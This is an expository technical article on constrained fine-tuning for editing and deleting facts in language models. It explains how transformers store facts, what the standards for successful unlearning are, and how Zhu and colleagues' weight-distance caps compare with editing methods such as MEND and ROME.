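# Constrained fine-tuning as a way to remove information from language models

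## What it means to delete information from a language model

Constrained fine-tuning is a way to remove chosen information from a language model by training it further under an explicit limit that protects the rest of what it has learned. Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* as a way to change facts, such as which team an athlete plays for. Researchers later applied it to deletion, as an alternative to model editing, a family of methods that change specific facts by altering the model in a targeted way. Whether either approach deletes anything depends on how a model stores a fact and on what counts as deletion.

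### How a model holds a fact

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Given "Marie Curie was born in the city of", a good model puts most of the probability on "Warsaw". The model calculates these probabilities using stored numbers called weights, or parameters. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, has about 8 billion of them. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives "Warsaw" a high probability, without anyone entering Marie Curie's birthplace by hand.

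Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which the calculation runs through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). The text enters as a list of vectors, one per token, and each layer adds something to each vector. Part of the layer, called attention, moves information between tokens, so that the vector at "Curie" can take in "Marie". The feed-forward part, also called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then works on each vector separately. It accounts for two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, argued that it behaves like a memory. They write it as

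$$FF(x) = f(x \cdot K^{\top}) \cdot V$$

where x is the incoming vector, K and V are weight matrices, and f is a simple function that, in the model they studied, turns negative numbers into zero. Each row of K is a "key". The better x matches a key, the more the layer adds of the corresponding row of V, the "value". A vector that stands for Marie Curie may match a number of keys whose values together push the output towards "Warsaw".

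Training needs a measure of error, the loss. Usually this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If "Warsaw" has probability 0.9, the loss on that token is about 0.1; at probability 0.01 it is about 4.6. The gradient of the loss tells, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step the other way:

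$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ is the set of all the weights, L is the loss and η is the step size. The original training repeats this update over trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure from the finished weights on a much smaller set of examples. To delete the birthplace this way, one can train the model to answer "I don't know", or reverse the sign of the step so that the probability of "Warsaw" falls (gradient ascent).

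### Why there is no record to erase

A database stores Marie Curie's birthplace in one cell of a table, and emptying that cell changes nothing else. Deleting the birthplace from a transformer is harder because, as Zhu and colleagues explain, each fact is stored across many weights and each weight can affect many facts.

Geva and colleagues studied this sharing directly in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 keys per layer. They sampled 160 keys and collected the 25 pieces of text that best matched each one. Graduate students, asked to look for patterns in these texts, found an average of 3.6 per key. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the keys in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the token ranked highest by the layer's combined output was not the top token for any single value in that layer.

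Recalling one fact also takes several layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B 2,000 prompts about named people and things, and searched for a minimal set of layers that the name had to pass through for the model to answer correctly. They fed the remaining layers data from a prompt about a different subject; if the answer was still correct, the model didn't need those layers. The sets averaged 5.91 layers, counting the embedding layer that first turns tokens into vectors. For 80.1% of the facts they also found an alternative set, usually larger and deeper in the model. It is unclear whether the model normally uses these alternatives or whether they are leftovers of training. Either way, they could make deletion harder, because the model may still be able to recall a fact through one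 set of layers after another is blocked.

Deleting a fact stated in one direction may not delete it in the reverse direction. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced the editing method ROME, reports that a model stores "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is Seattle's landmark", so changing both takes two edits. Similarly, a model that no longer completes "Marie Curie was born in" might still name her when asked for a famous physicist from Warsaw.

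The same weights store many facts, partly because a model has too few dimensions to give each fact its own. A vector of 4,096 numbers allows only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and the training data contains far more facts than that. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) explains that once concepts outnumber the available dimensions, the network must encode them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

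The overlap makes a small change spread. Take a single weight matrix W that turns an input vector k, standing for Marie Curie, into an output Wk. One step of gradient descent on the Curie example changes W by −η g kᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. For another input k′, say Pierre Curie, the output then shifts by

$$\Delta W\, k' = -\eta\, g\,(k \cdot k')$$

This is zero only if k and k′ are at right angles. Otherwise, the output for Pierre Curie also changes, in proportion to how much his vector overlaps with hers.

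Training a network for many steps on a handful of examples, without including other facts in the loss to preserve them, causes catastrophic forgetting, in which the network learns the new material and abruptly loses much of the old. Zhu and colleagues measured this effect on BERT-Base, a model of 110 million parameters that fills in a masked word. The model started with 50.50% accuracy on a collection of 34,039 facts. They then trained one layer on new answers to 32 of those facts, with no constraint. The model learned 77.5% to 82.5% of the new answers, but its accuracy on all the other facts fell to 0.37% when they trained the first layer, 15.09% when they trained a middle layer, and 1.12% when they trained the last.

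Results on newer models are more mixed. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), which tabulates earlier studies, lists losses of about 2% and about 10% on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, and a comparison in which some models degraded sharply while others barely changed. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) still describes forgetting as inevitable when training continues on new data, and says the usual remedy, mixing in the original data, is often impossible because that data is inaccessible. One study in the 2025 table found that fine-tuning had skewed the model's guess about which task it faced but had not erased its ability to do the old one. Fine-tuning intended to delete information could likewise leave that information in the model.

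### Three standards of success

People want to remove information from language models for different reasons. Some of it is personal data, and Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people request erasure when someone has processed their data unlawfully (Velli, 2024). Some is copyrighted text, over which rights holders have sued OpenAI and Meta. Some could help a person build a weapon. Some is out of date, and the aim is then more to replace it than to remove it. A method that works well enough for updating an old fact may be useless for removing someone's home address.

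The least demanding standard for deletion is that the model no longer gives the answer. For example, asking it where Marie Curie was born does not produce "Warsaw". A model trained to decline the question meets this standard while still holding the fact. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, consider that a problem when the model could describe how to make a bioweapon and has only been trained not to.

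It is harder to ensure that nobody can extract the answer. An attacker can rephrase the question many times or, with access to the weights, read the vectors that pass between layers. Patil and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer appears anywhere among B candidates that the attacker collects, because they reason that a phone number is hardly private if it is one of ten guesses. Reading the intermediate vectors is promising because the answer can form in early layers. When Hochman and colleagues tested Llama, the vectors at the subject's name needed no further processing after layer 4.61 of 32, on average. A change that suppresses "Warsaw" only near the output could leave the earlier processing intact. The European Data Protection Board sets a comparable standard for anonymous models, which Privacy Laws & Business summarises in *EDPB issues Opinion on use of personal data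 in AI models*. It must be very unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data went into the model, or extract that data from it.

Deletion should also be durable, meaning that the answer should not return after further training. A relearning test trains the model a little more on material that does not contain the deleted fact, then repeats the question. If the model answers "Warsaw" again, the weights very probably held the fact all along, since the new material did not supply it. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) cites work in which supposedly forgotten content reappeared after a small amount of fine-tuning, and even after quantization, the routine practice of storing weights at lower precision to save memory. Durability matters most for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot control their later training.

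### The model that never saw the data

These standards describe failures to avoid. As their example of success, researchers use the model that training without the unwanted data would have produced. The training data D consists of a forget set F, which contains the examples whose content the developer wants to remove, and a retain set R, which contains the remaining examples, on which the model should behave as before. Yoon and colleagues call unlearning exact if the updated model follows the same probability distribution as a model trained from scratch on R alone. (Training involves chance, so the same data can yield a range of slightly different models.) Approximate unlearning allows the two distributions to differ by no more than a chosen tolerance.

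A lower score on the deleted fact is not always better, because even the retrained model may sometimes get the fact right. A model that never read where Marie Curie was born might still guess Warsaw from her maiden name, Skłodowska. A model that gives "Warsaw" a probability of zero behaves differently from one that doesn't know, and that difference could reveal that somebody removed something.

*Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls retraining "computationally prohibitive for modern LLMs", and Zhu and colleagues add that even finding every sentence that supports a given fact in a huge body of raw text is hard. So researchers build small cases where they can compare an unlearned model with a retrained one. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, each with a birthplace, parents, awards and books, and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned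 models on all 200, then tried to remove what the models had learned about 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors are fictitious, a model fine-tuned only on the remaining ones shows how a model behaves without any training on the others. None of the four existing methods they tried unlearned effectively when compared with such a model.

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for attempts to match a model retrained without the data, and would call most other work suppression, editing or refusal. They are right that a model's failure to produce an answer does not show that the influence of the data is gone. But retraining is not the right target for every purpose. A model retrained without a set of papers on pathogens would count as having perfectly unlearned them, yet it might still be dangerous because it could piece the same method together from textbooks. In practice,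 researchers use "unlearning" for the removal of both data and knowledge.

When the target is a fact rather than a batch of documents, someone also has to decide what the forget and retain sets contain. The forget set for Marie Curie's birthplace would be a collection of questions and statements that reveal it. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, point out that the model has to forget a few facts under many phrasings but retain every fact outside the target. Any actual retain set is a small sample of those other facts, and the choice of sample in effect determines how far the forgetting may spread. If it leaves out everyone else born in Warsaw, training has no signal to protect their birthplaces. Maini and colleagues check for such damage at increasing distances from the target, first on the other invented authors, then on real authors, then on general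 facts about the world.

### Limits, penalties and edits

Constrained fine-tuning trains a model to forget information while keeping some measure of change or damage under a stated limit. Penalised fine-tuning adds a term to the loss that discourages damage but sets no limit on it. Model editing makes a targeted change to the model to alter what it outputs about specific facts. Often the change is to one or a few weight matrices and is calculated directly from a formula, as in ROME and its successor MEMIT.

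The gap between a limit and a penalty is easiest to see in symbols. Penalised fine-tuning, in the usual form that *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) sets out, minimises

$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where λ sets the weight of retention against forgetting. It works as an exchange rate: a big enough gain on the forget set can pay for any amount of harm to the retain set. Constrained fine-tuning minimises L_forget alone, subject to a measure of change or damage staying at or below a number δ, and no gain in forgetting can buy a breach of that limit.

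Researchers do not always separate these categories. *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2023) lists constrained fine-tuning as one approach to knowledge editing, and *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats deletion as an edit whose new answer is a refusal.

"Constrained fine-tuning" has a narrow and a broad sense, both with roots in the work of Zhu and colleagues. They wrote that the ideal constraint would cap how much the average loss on the unmodified facts may rise. Enforcing that cap takes a lot of computation, so they capped the distance between the new weights and the old ones instead. In the narrow sense, the term means fine-tuning under this cap on weight change. In the broad sense, it covers any explicit limit meant to protect the rest of the model's knowledge, whether on how far the weights move, which weights or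 directions may move, or how much performance on other data may fall. Meeting one kind of limit does not guarantee meeting the others. A model can stay very close to its old weights and still lose facts if the small changes fall on weights that those facts depend on.

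## Fine-tuning within a limit on weight change (2020)

Zhu and colleagues wanted to correct outdated facts in a model without retraining it. In one of their examples, a model gives Eliud Kipchoge as the marathon world record holder. Once somebody runs faster, that answer needs to be updated without changing the other facts stored in the model.

### From a cap on loss to a cap on distance

Their ideal constraint was a cap on added loss over the unchanged facts. To write it out, let M be the m training examples that state the new answers, U the n examples that support all the unchanged facts, and θ₀ the original weights. The ideal new weights θ solve

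$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x \in M} L(x;\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x' \in U}\big(L(x';\theta) - L(x';\theta_0)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

Here ε is the largest allowed rise in the average loss over U. Even this ideal condition limits only the average, not the loss on each example. If U has a million examples and ε is 0.01, the total loss may rise by 10,000. Lowering the probability of one answer from 0.9 to 0.01 adds about 4.5 to that total, so the model could forget about 2,200 examples and still meet the condition.

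Checking the condition takes a lot of computation because every training step changes the weights, which means running the model over all of U again after each step. One of the two datasets in the paper has 1,282,567 training examples, about 38 per fact, so changing 32 facts takes roughly 1,200 examples, while checking the rest takes more than a million. If U included everything a model learned in its original training, the check would be impossible because nobody could list all of it.

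Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced the cap on loss with a cap on how far the weights may move:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x \in M} L(x;\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\theta - \theta_0\| \le \delta$$

The reason for limiting the weight change is that the loss varies smoothly with the weights, so a small enough change should leave the loss on the other facts nearly the same. Checking the limit requires only comparing the new weights with the old ones, without any examples of the unchanged facts. The compute needed for training therefore depends only on how many facts are to change.

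The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so capping it keeps the weights inside a ball around their original position. The L-infinity norm is the largest change in any single weight, so capping it keeps them inside a box.

### Step, then project

To keep the weight change within the limit, Zhu and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which takes an ordinary training step and, if the new weights fall outside the allowed region, moves them to the nearest point inside it. They computed each step with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.

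1. Draw a batch of examples of the new facts and compute the average gradient g.
2. Update two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients (call it a) and one of their squares (b).
3. Move every weight by −η a/√b, with a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero. Call the result θ̃.
4. Project θ̃ back into the allowed region, and start again.

For the L2 cap, the projection is

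$$\theta_0 + (\tilde\theta - \theta_0)\cdot \min\left\{\frac{\delta}{\|\tilde\theta - \theta_0\|_2},\ 1\right\}$$

which shrinks the whole change in proportion until its length is δ. For the L-infinity cap it is

$$\theta_0 + \min\{\max\{\tilde\theta - \theta_0,\ -\delta\},\ \delta\}$$

applied to each weight separately, so that any weight that has moved too far stops at δ and the others keep their new values. Here is what both do to a model of three weights when δ is 0.002:

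| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5000 | −0.2000 | 0.1000 |
| After the Adam step | 0.5040 | −0.2010 | 0.1080 |
| After L-infinity projection | 0.5020 | −0.2010 | 0.1020 |
| After L2 projection | 0.5009 | −0.2002 | 0.1018 |

The changes of 0.004, −0.001 and 0.008 have an L2 length of 0.009, so the L2 projection multiplies each of them by 2/9. Weight 2 loses most of its small change because weight 3 changed a lot. The L-infinity projection keeps weight 2's change at −0.001.

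The direction of steepest improvement also depends on the norm that measures the step (*Spectral Unlearning*, 2026). For small moves, the change in loss is approximately the sum of each weight's gradient times its movement. Under an L2 limit, the best move changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Under an L-infinity limit, the best move shifts every weight by the full δ against the sign of its gradient, however small that gradient is. An L-infinity limit therefore tends to produce a small change in nearly every weight. Zhu and colleagues tried both norms and found L-infinity consistently more stable.

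Ten months earlier, Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020) had already projected weights back towards a pretrained model, in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*. They did it layer by layer in image classifiers, to get better accuracy on a new task. They preferred projection to a penalty because it guarantees the limit with any optimiser, and it also performed better in their experiments. They warned that adding a projection to Adam is a heuristic, because Adam has no guarantee of converging even without a constraint. The warning applies here too. The weights will certainly stay within the limit, but they may not be the best weights within it.

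### Small changes add up

A cap of 0.002 is only 0.4% of weight 1 in the example, but it applies to each of BERT-Base's 110 million weights separately, so the total change can be much larger. If every weight moved by the full 0.002, the L2 distance from the original model would be 0.002 × √110,000,000, or about 21. One of its 12 layers, with about 7.1 million weights, could move by about 5.3.

The effect of these small changes depends on whether they reinforce one another. Many units in BERT-Base multiply 768 inputs by 768 weights and add up the results. Suppose every input is either 1 or −1. If the weights each move by 0.002 in random directions, the output typically shifts by about 0.06. If each weight instead moves in the direction of its input's sign, the output shifts by 768 × 0.002, or about 1.5. Training produces the second kind of change for the examples it works on because that changes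 their output fastest. Any other fact with a similar input vector gets much of the same shift.

Gouk and colleagues argued for a norm that measures this worst case directly. It adds up the absolute changes in the weights that feed each output and takes the largest total. They found it better than Euclidean distance in theory and in most of their experiments. Zhu and colleagues tried only the L2 and L-infinity norms.

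### What the cap saved

The two test collections came from existing datasets. T-REx contains 34,039 facts covering 41 relations, such as place of birth. Its training examples are Wikipedia sentences with the answer hidden, for instance one that introduces Natalie Lowe as a professional dancer from [MASK]. The test uses a plain template: "Natalie Lowe was born in [MASK]." zsRE has 147,905 facts in its training set, phrased as questions. Its test also uses different wording from the training set.

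To change a fact, Zhu and colleagues replaced its answer in every training and test example. They drew the new answer at random from the answers to other facts with the same relation, so Lowe's birthplace might change from Sydney to London. Most experiments started from a model they had already fine-tuned on the original facts, which raised BERT-Base's accuracy on T-REx from 28.85% to 50.50%. They then changed between 32 and 2,048 facts and measured accuracy on the changed facts and on all the others. They chose the δ that gave the highest average of the two accuracies.

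Training the last layer of BERT-Base on 32 new answers without limiting the weight change erased nearly all of the model's knowledge of the other facts. When the same layer was trained with an L-infinity limit on the change, the model learned 77.84% of the new answers, about five percentage points less than without the limit, and kept 43.40% accuracy on the other facts.

The remaining damage is still large in absolute terms. A fall from 50.50% to 43.40% over some 34,000 facts is about 2,400 fewer correct answers, in exchange for 25 new ones. Other models show a similar pattern when 32 facts change:

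| Model | Accuracy before | Changed facts after | Other facts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, last layer | 50.50% | 77.84% | 43.40% |
| BERT-Large, last layer | 51.39% | 72.80% | 44.70% |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | 47.96% | 75.42% | 25.56% |
| FaE, weights outside the transformer | 60.38% | 75.00% | 57.38% |

ALBERT uses the same weights in all its layers, so training one layer changes them all. The model lost nearly half its accuracy on the other facts.

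FaE is a version of BERT with an added table of facts that people can edit by hand. When Zhu and colleagues edited the table alone, the model gave the new answer for only 46.88% of the changed facts. Its ordinary weights had also learned the old answers, which conflicted with the table. To reach 75%, they also had to train the weights that connect the table to the model's predictions.

The paper also reports a test of leaving BERT's weights alone and consulting a separate store of changed examples whenever a new question resembled one of them, but this worked badly. At its most permissive setting, the system gave the new answer for 12.50% of the changed facts and kept only 2.29% accuracy on the others. Part of the reason is that questions with the same answer have similar representations inside the model, so changing Charles Darwin's birthplace to France in the store is likely to change the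 system's answer for Shakespeare's too.

### Choosing δ

The effect of δ is clearest in a set of results for BERT-Base as it came from pretraining, without the extra round of training on T-REx. Zhu and colleagues changed 32 facts by training its first layer:

| Cap δ | Changed facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 28.85% |
| 0.001 | 15.63% | 27.78% |
| 0.002 | 58.13% | 23.51% |
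| 0.004 | 71.25% | 17.69% |
| No cap | 75.00% | 0.30% |

Doubling the cap from 0.001 to 0.002 raised the score on the changed facts by 42.5 points and lowered the score on the others by 4.3. Doubling it again raised the first score by only 13.1 points and lowered the second by 5.8. No setting in the table produced most of the new answers without lowering the score on the other facts.

The best setting depends on the measure. The average of the two columns is highest at 0.004, where the model has lost nearly two-fifths of its accuracy on other facts. That average gives 32 changed facts as much weight as 34,007 unchanged ones. Someone who wants to correct a few errors in a working product would probably prefer 0.002 or make no change.

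Choosing δ also partly offsets the method's main advantage, which is that training needs no data on the unchanged facts. The only way to tell whether a value of δ is safe is to measure the damage to the model's knowledge of those facts, which requires such data. Measuring this once per candidate value takes much less compute than measuring it at every training step, but a developer with no sample of what the model should retain would have to guess.

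### Freezing all but one layer

Most of the best results come from combining the cap on distance with a limit on which weights may move. Zhu and colleagues froze the whole model except one layer, and this generally beat training every layer under a cap. Although the full model can make any change that one layer can within the same cap, training all of it requires a smaller δ to avoid damage, which rules out the larger changes that a single layer can safely make.

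For 32 facts, the best layer to fine-tune was the last if the model had already trained on T-REx, and the first if it had not. As the number of facts grew, the first layer became better than the last in the already-trained models too. Zhu and colleagues do not explain why.

Performance fell as the number of changed facts rose, which the paper attributes to the limited capacity of one layer. With 512 changed facts, about 1.5% of the collection, training only the first layer gave BERT-Base 72.85% accuracy on the changed facts but only 21.06% on the others. Training only the last layer gave 69.86% and 14.71%. With 2,048 changed facts the results were worse still, especially on the unchanged facts.

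Zhu and colleagues tried to prevent forgetting by mixing unchanged facts into training. Every batch had 128 examples of changed facts and 128 of unchanged facts. Without a cap on weight change, the model still forgot. With a cap and 512 changed facts, mixing raised the average score slightly for the last layer, from 42.3% to 43.0%, but lowered it for the first and middle layers. They blame an imbalance, since over ten rounds of training the model saw every example of the changed facts ten times but only about a tenth of the examples of unchanged facts.

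When 32 facts were changed, mixing looks better by number of facts than by average accuracy. It raised accuracy on the other facts from 43.40% to 46.47% and cut accuracy on the changed ones from 77.84% to 74.31%, so the average of the two fell slightly. But the model got about 1,000 more of the other facts right and only about one fewer of the changed ones. Most people who wanted to protect the model's other knowledge would accept that trade.

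### Weighting the limit by importance

A cap of δ on every weight treats all weights alike, although some matter far more than others. Zhu and colleagues considered a limit that takes this into account. For a small change Δ = θ − θ₀, the average loss on the other facts rises by approximately

$$\nabla L_U(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H\, \Delta$$

where H is a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If the original model sits at a minimum of this loss, its gradient there is zero and the first term vanishes. The ideal condition then becomes

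$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H\, \Delta \le \varepsilon$$

With the usual loss, they equate H with the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predicted probabilities are to its weights. If the curvature is 100 for one weight and 1 for another, moving the first by 0.002 counts as much toward the limit as moving the second by 0.02. This limit would allow larger changes where they do less harm, so it should protect the other facts better than giving every weight the same limit.

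The full matrix for one layer of BERT-Base would have about 50 trillion entries, and the calculation is hard to do for many examples at once. Zhu and colleagues instead used an approximation computed on batches of 128 examples, and found that it did no better than the L-infinity cap. They left a fuller study to others.

The approximation may be the cause. Fisher information depends on the squared gradients of individual examples. Averaging the gradients in a batch before squaring them lets opposite gradients cancel, so a weight that matters to many facts can appear unimportant. The assumption of a minimum is also doubtful, and it clearly fails for the pretrained BERT-Base, since further training on T-REx raised its accuracy by more than 20 points.

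In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) returned to the same idea and addressed both problems. They point out that developers seldom train large language models all the way to a minimum. So they measure damage after subtracting the first-order effect of any change in the model's outputs, which leaves only a curvature term even when the model is not at a minimum. They then approximate the curvature of each layer with two much smaller matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. This approximation made the method practical on Llama 3 8B, which is about 70 times the size of BERT-Base. The method changed 3,000 facts in that model with little loss of general ability. The disappointing 2020 result is therefore weak evidence against limits weighted by importance.

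### Do nearby weights mean nearby behaviour?

The method assumes that a model whose weights have barely moved will behave much as before. Continuity guarantees this for a small enough δ but does not establish how small, and δ also has to be large enough for the model to learn the new answers. If every model inside the box behaved like the original, none would give a new answer for Natalie Lowe's birthplace. So any useful box contains models that behave differently, including some that differ on facts nobody meant to change, and the cap does not steer training away from those.

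De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, made a similar objection: a tiny change in the weights can produce completely different outputs on many inputs. They reran the method on a BERT model that judges whether claims are true and on BART, a model that writes out answers to questions. They changed one fact at a time and counted how many of the model's other predictions stayed the same. The results for question answering were:

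| Method | Successful changes | Other predictions kept |
|---|---|---|
| All layers, no cap | 100% | 67.55% |
| All layers, capped | 80.65% | 95.56% |
| First layer only, no cap | 98.68% | 91.43% |
| First layer only, capped | 81.44% | 92.86% |

The cap clearly protects other predictions when every layer can change. Freezing all layers except the first gave most of that protection without a cap, with hardly any loss of success, and adding a cap helped little. But on the fact-checking task, freezing meant that the change carried over to only 42.24% of rephrased claims, against 95.58% when all layers could change. The low success rate of the capped runs may be partly due to the values of δ that De Cao and colleagues tried. The largest was 0.001, at which BERT-Base had learned only 15.63% of its new answers in the earlier experiments.

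De Cao and colleagues tested the assumption more directly by training a second neural network to propose weight changes. One version had to keep the changes small in L2 distance, and another had to keep the model's output probabilities on other inputs close to the original. Both made the intended change at least 94% of the time, but the version that limited weight distance preserved fewer than half of the other predictions, while the version that limited outputs preserved about 98%. This is strong evidence that limiting changes in weights is a poor substitute for limiting changes in behaviour. It is not quite a test of Zhu and colleagues' method, because De Cao and colleagues enforced both limits through a term in the loss rather than by projection.

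Later work on forgetting in general suggests the same. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained many copies of a small image classifier on a new task and tested which quantities predicted how much each copy forgot of an old one. The total absolute change in the weights explained 34% of the variation in forgetting, and a distance weighted by Fisher information explained 58%. The change in the model's output probabilities, measured on the new task alone, explained 96%, and 71% in their language models. This measure is also an imperfect predictor, since *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between changes in output and forgetting in language models.

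Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) report a comparable result for deletion in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They used several methods to remove information about invented authors from Llama 3.2 3B, then scored each resulting model on everything it was supposed to retain. A model trained without those authors scored 0.658. Gradient ascent moved the weights by an L2 distance of 1.363, and the score fell to 0.384. RMU, which disrupts the model's internal vectors for the unwanted text, moved the weights slightly further, by 1.488, but the score was 0.664. Setting selected weights to zero moved the model by 182.2, more than 100 times as far as gradient ascent, yet the score was higher, at 0.499.

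For a given model, layer and set of facts, a tighter cap reduces the damage, as the results for BERT-Base show. But the size of δ alone is a poor predictor of the damage, because it matters more which weights move and in which directions.

### Replacing a fact is not deleting it

Zhu and colleagues mention privacy uses for their method, including overwriting sensitive information that a model has memorised. But in every experiment they taught the model a different answer. They checked whether it now gave London as Natalie Lowe's birthplace, but not whether the original answer, Sydney, had become the second most likely or would return under a different prompt. Replacement is also a poor fit for personal data, because replacing a real person's address with a false one creates a new problem.

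A small δ may make deletion less likely to survive quantization. *QUAIL* (2026) points out that unlearning usually changes each weight by much less than half the gap between neighbouring 4-bit values, which can be 0.01 to 0.1. A weight that moves by 0.002 has roughly a 20% chance of rounding to a different value when the gap is 0.01, and a 2% chance when it is 0.1. Most weights would then round to the same values as before the deletion.

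To delete a fact, one can keep the limit δ on weight change and change the training objective. The 2020 experiments minimised −log p(new answer). For deletion, the target can be a refusal, or the training can minimise log p(old answer), which is gradient ascent on the loss for the original fact. With a refusal as the target, the loss is close to zero once the model refuses confidently, and the updates shrink. Log p(old answer) has no lower limit, since it keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a proof that gradient ascent can make a transformer's weights grow without bound. The limit stops this growth, so δ largely determines how far deletion by gradient ascent goes.

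## Model editing arrives and constrained fine-tuning becomes the baseline (2021 to early 2023)

From 2021, researchers developed methods meant to change single facts more precisely than fine-tuning can, and used constrained fine-tuning as a baseline. Nearly all of these experiments replaced facts rather than deleting them, but the same methods can delete a fact if given a different target.

### Editors that learn to edit

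The first of these methods came from De Cao and colleagues, who trained a network to propose weight changes. One version limited how much an edit could change the model's other outputs. The limit started loose, and they multiplied it by 0.8 whenever the network succeeded on more than 90% of its edits. The limit applied only while the network was being trained, so later edits could exceed it.

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND, which learns to improve the ordinary fine-tuning gradient. For one weight matrix and one token, this gradient is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column of numbers multiplied by a row. A 10,000 by 10,000 matrix has 100 million entries, but if it has rank one, 20,000 numbers describe it completely. MEND's small networks take in those 20,000 numbers and return a better column and row. They learn from example edits, each paired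 with a rephrased version whose answer should also change and an unrelated question whose answer should not.

Mitchell and colleagues argued that fine-tuning on a single example overfits even with a limit on how far the weights can move, meaning that it changes unrelated answers and fails to carry over to rephrased questions. Later results supported the claim about rephrased questions more clearly than the claim about unrelated answers.

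### ROME: calculating the change

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, needs no training on example edits. The paper first looks for where GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) recalls a fact. It uses causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal. The second adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely. The third repeats the noisy run but restores one internal vector to its value from the normal run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carried information about the answer.

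Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject's name, around layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the feed-forward outputs of ten neighbouring layers at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring their attention outputs recovered 1.6. The researchers concluded that the feed-forward parts of the middle layers look up facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

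ROME changes the second weight matrix of one such feed-forward part. Call the matrix W. Its input k, which the first matrix produces, serves as the key, and its output Wk as the value. Let K now be a matrix whose columns are the keys for everything the layer already stores, and V the matching values. To add a new pair, k\* and v\*, ROME solves

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

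This has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}, \qquad C = K K^{\top}$$

The first bracket is the difference between the value the layer should return and the value it returns now. The rest determines what share of that difference each input receives, which is exactly 1 for k\*. C is the key covariance matrix, which measures how strongly existing inputs point in each direction. Nobody has a list of everything the layer stores, so the researchers estimated C from 100,000 input vectors that Wikipedia text produces at that layer.

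A case with two dimensions shows what C does. Suppose ordinary text uses the first direction 100 times as heavily as the second, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, and let k\* be (1, 1). The smallest weight change in L2 distance that stores the new pair ignores C, and ROME's does not:

| Other input | Share received, smallest L2 change | Share received, ROME |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the common direction | 50% | 1% |
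| (0, 1), the rare direction | 50% | 99% |

ROME puts nearly all of the change into the direction that text seldom uses. The total squared disturbance over ordinary inputs is about 25 times smaller, but the few inputs that use that direction receive almost the whole change. AlphaEdit, a later method, goes further by keeping the update out of the directions that retained knowledge uses.

One of the paper's examples makes GPT-2 XL treat Pierre Curie as a medical scientist. The edit has three steps:

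1. Run the model on short random texts that end in "Pierre Curie", and average the keys at the last token. This gives k\*.
2. Freeze the weights and adjust the layer's output vector by gradient descent, for at most 20 steps, until the model completes "Pierre Curie's area of work is" with "medicine". A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions after "Pierre Curie is a" close to what they were, so that he remains a person. The result is v\*.
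3. Put both vectors into the formula and replace W.

The whole edit takes about two seconds on one GPU. It still uses gradient descent, but to find a single vector rather than to change the weights. To delete a fact, researchers can change the goal of the second step to, for example, making the old answer unlikely.

### What each method guarantees

Zhu and colleagues minimised the loss on the new facts while limiting how much the weights could change. ROME instead makes the new fact the constraint and minimises the disturbance to everything else.

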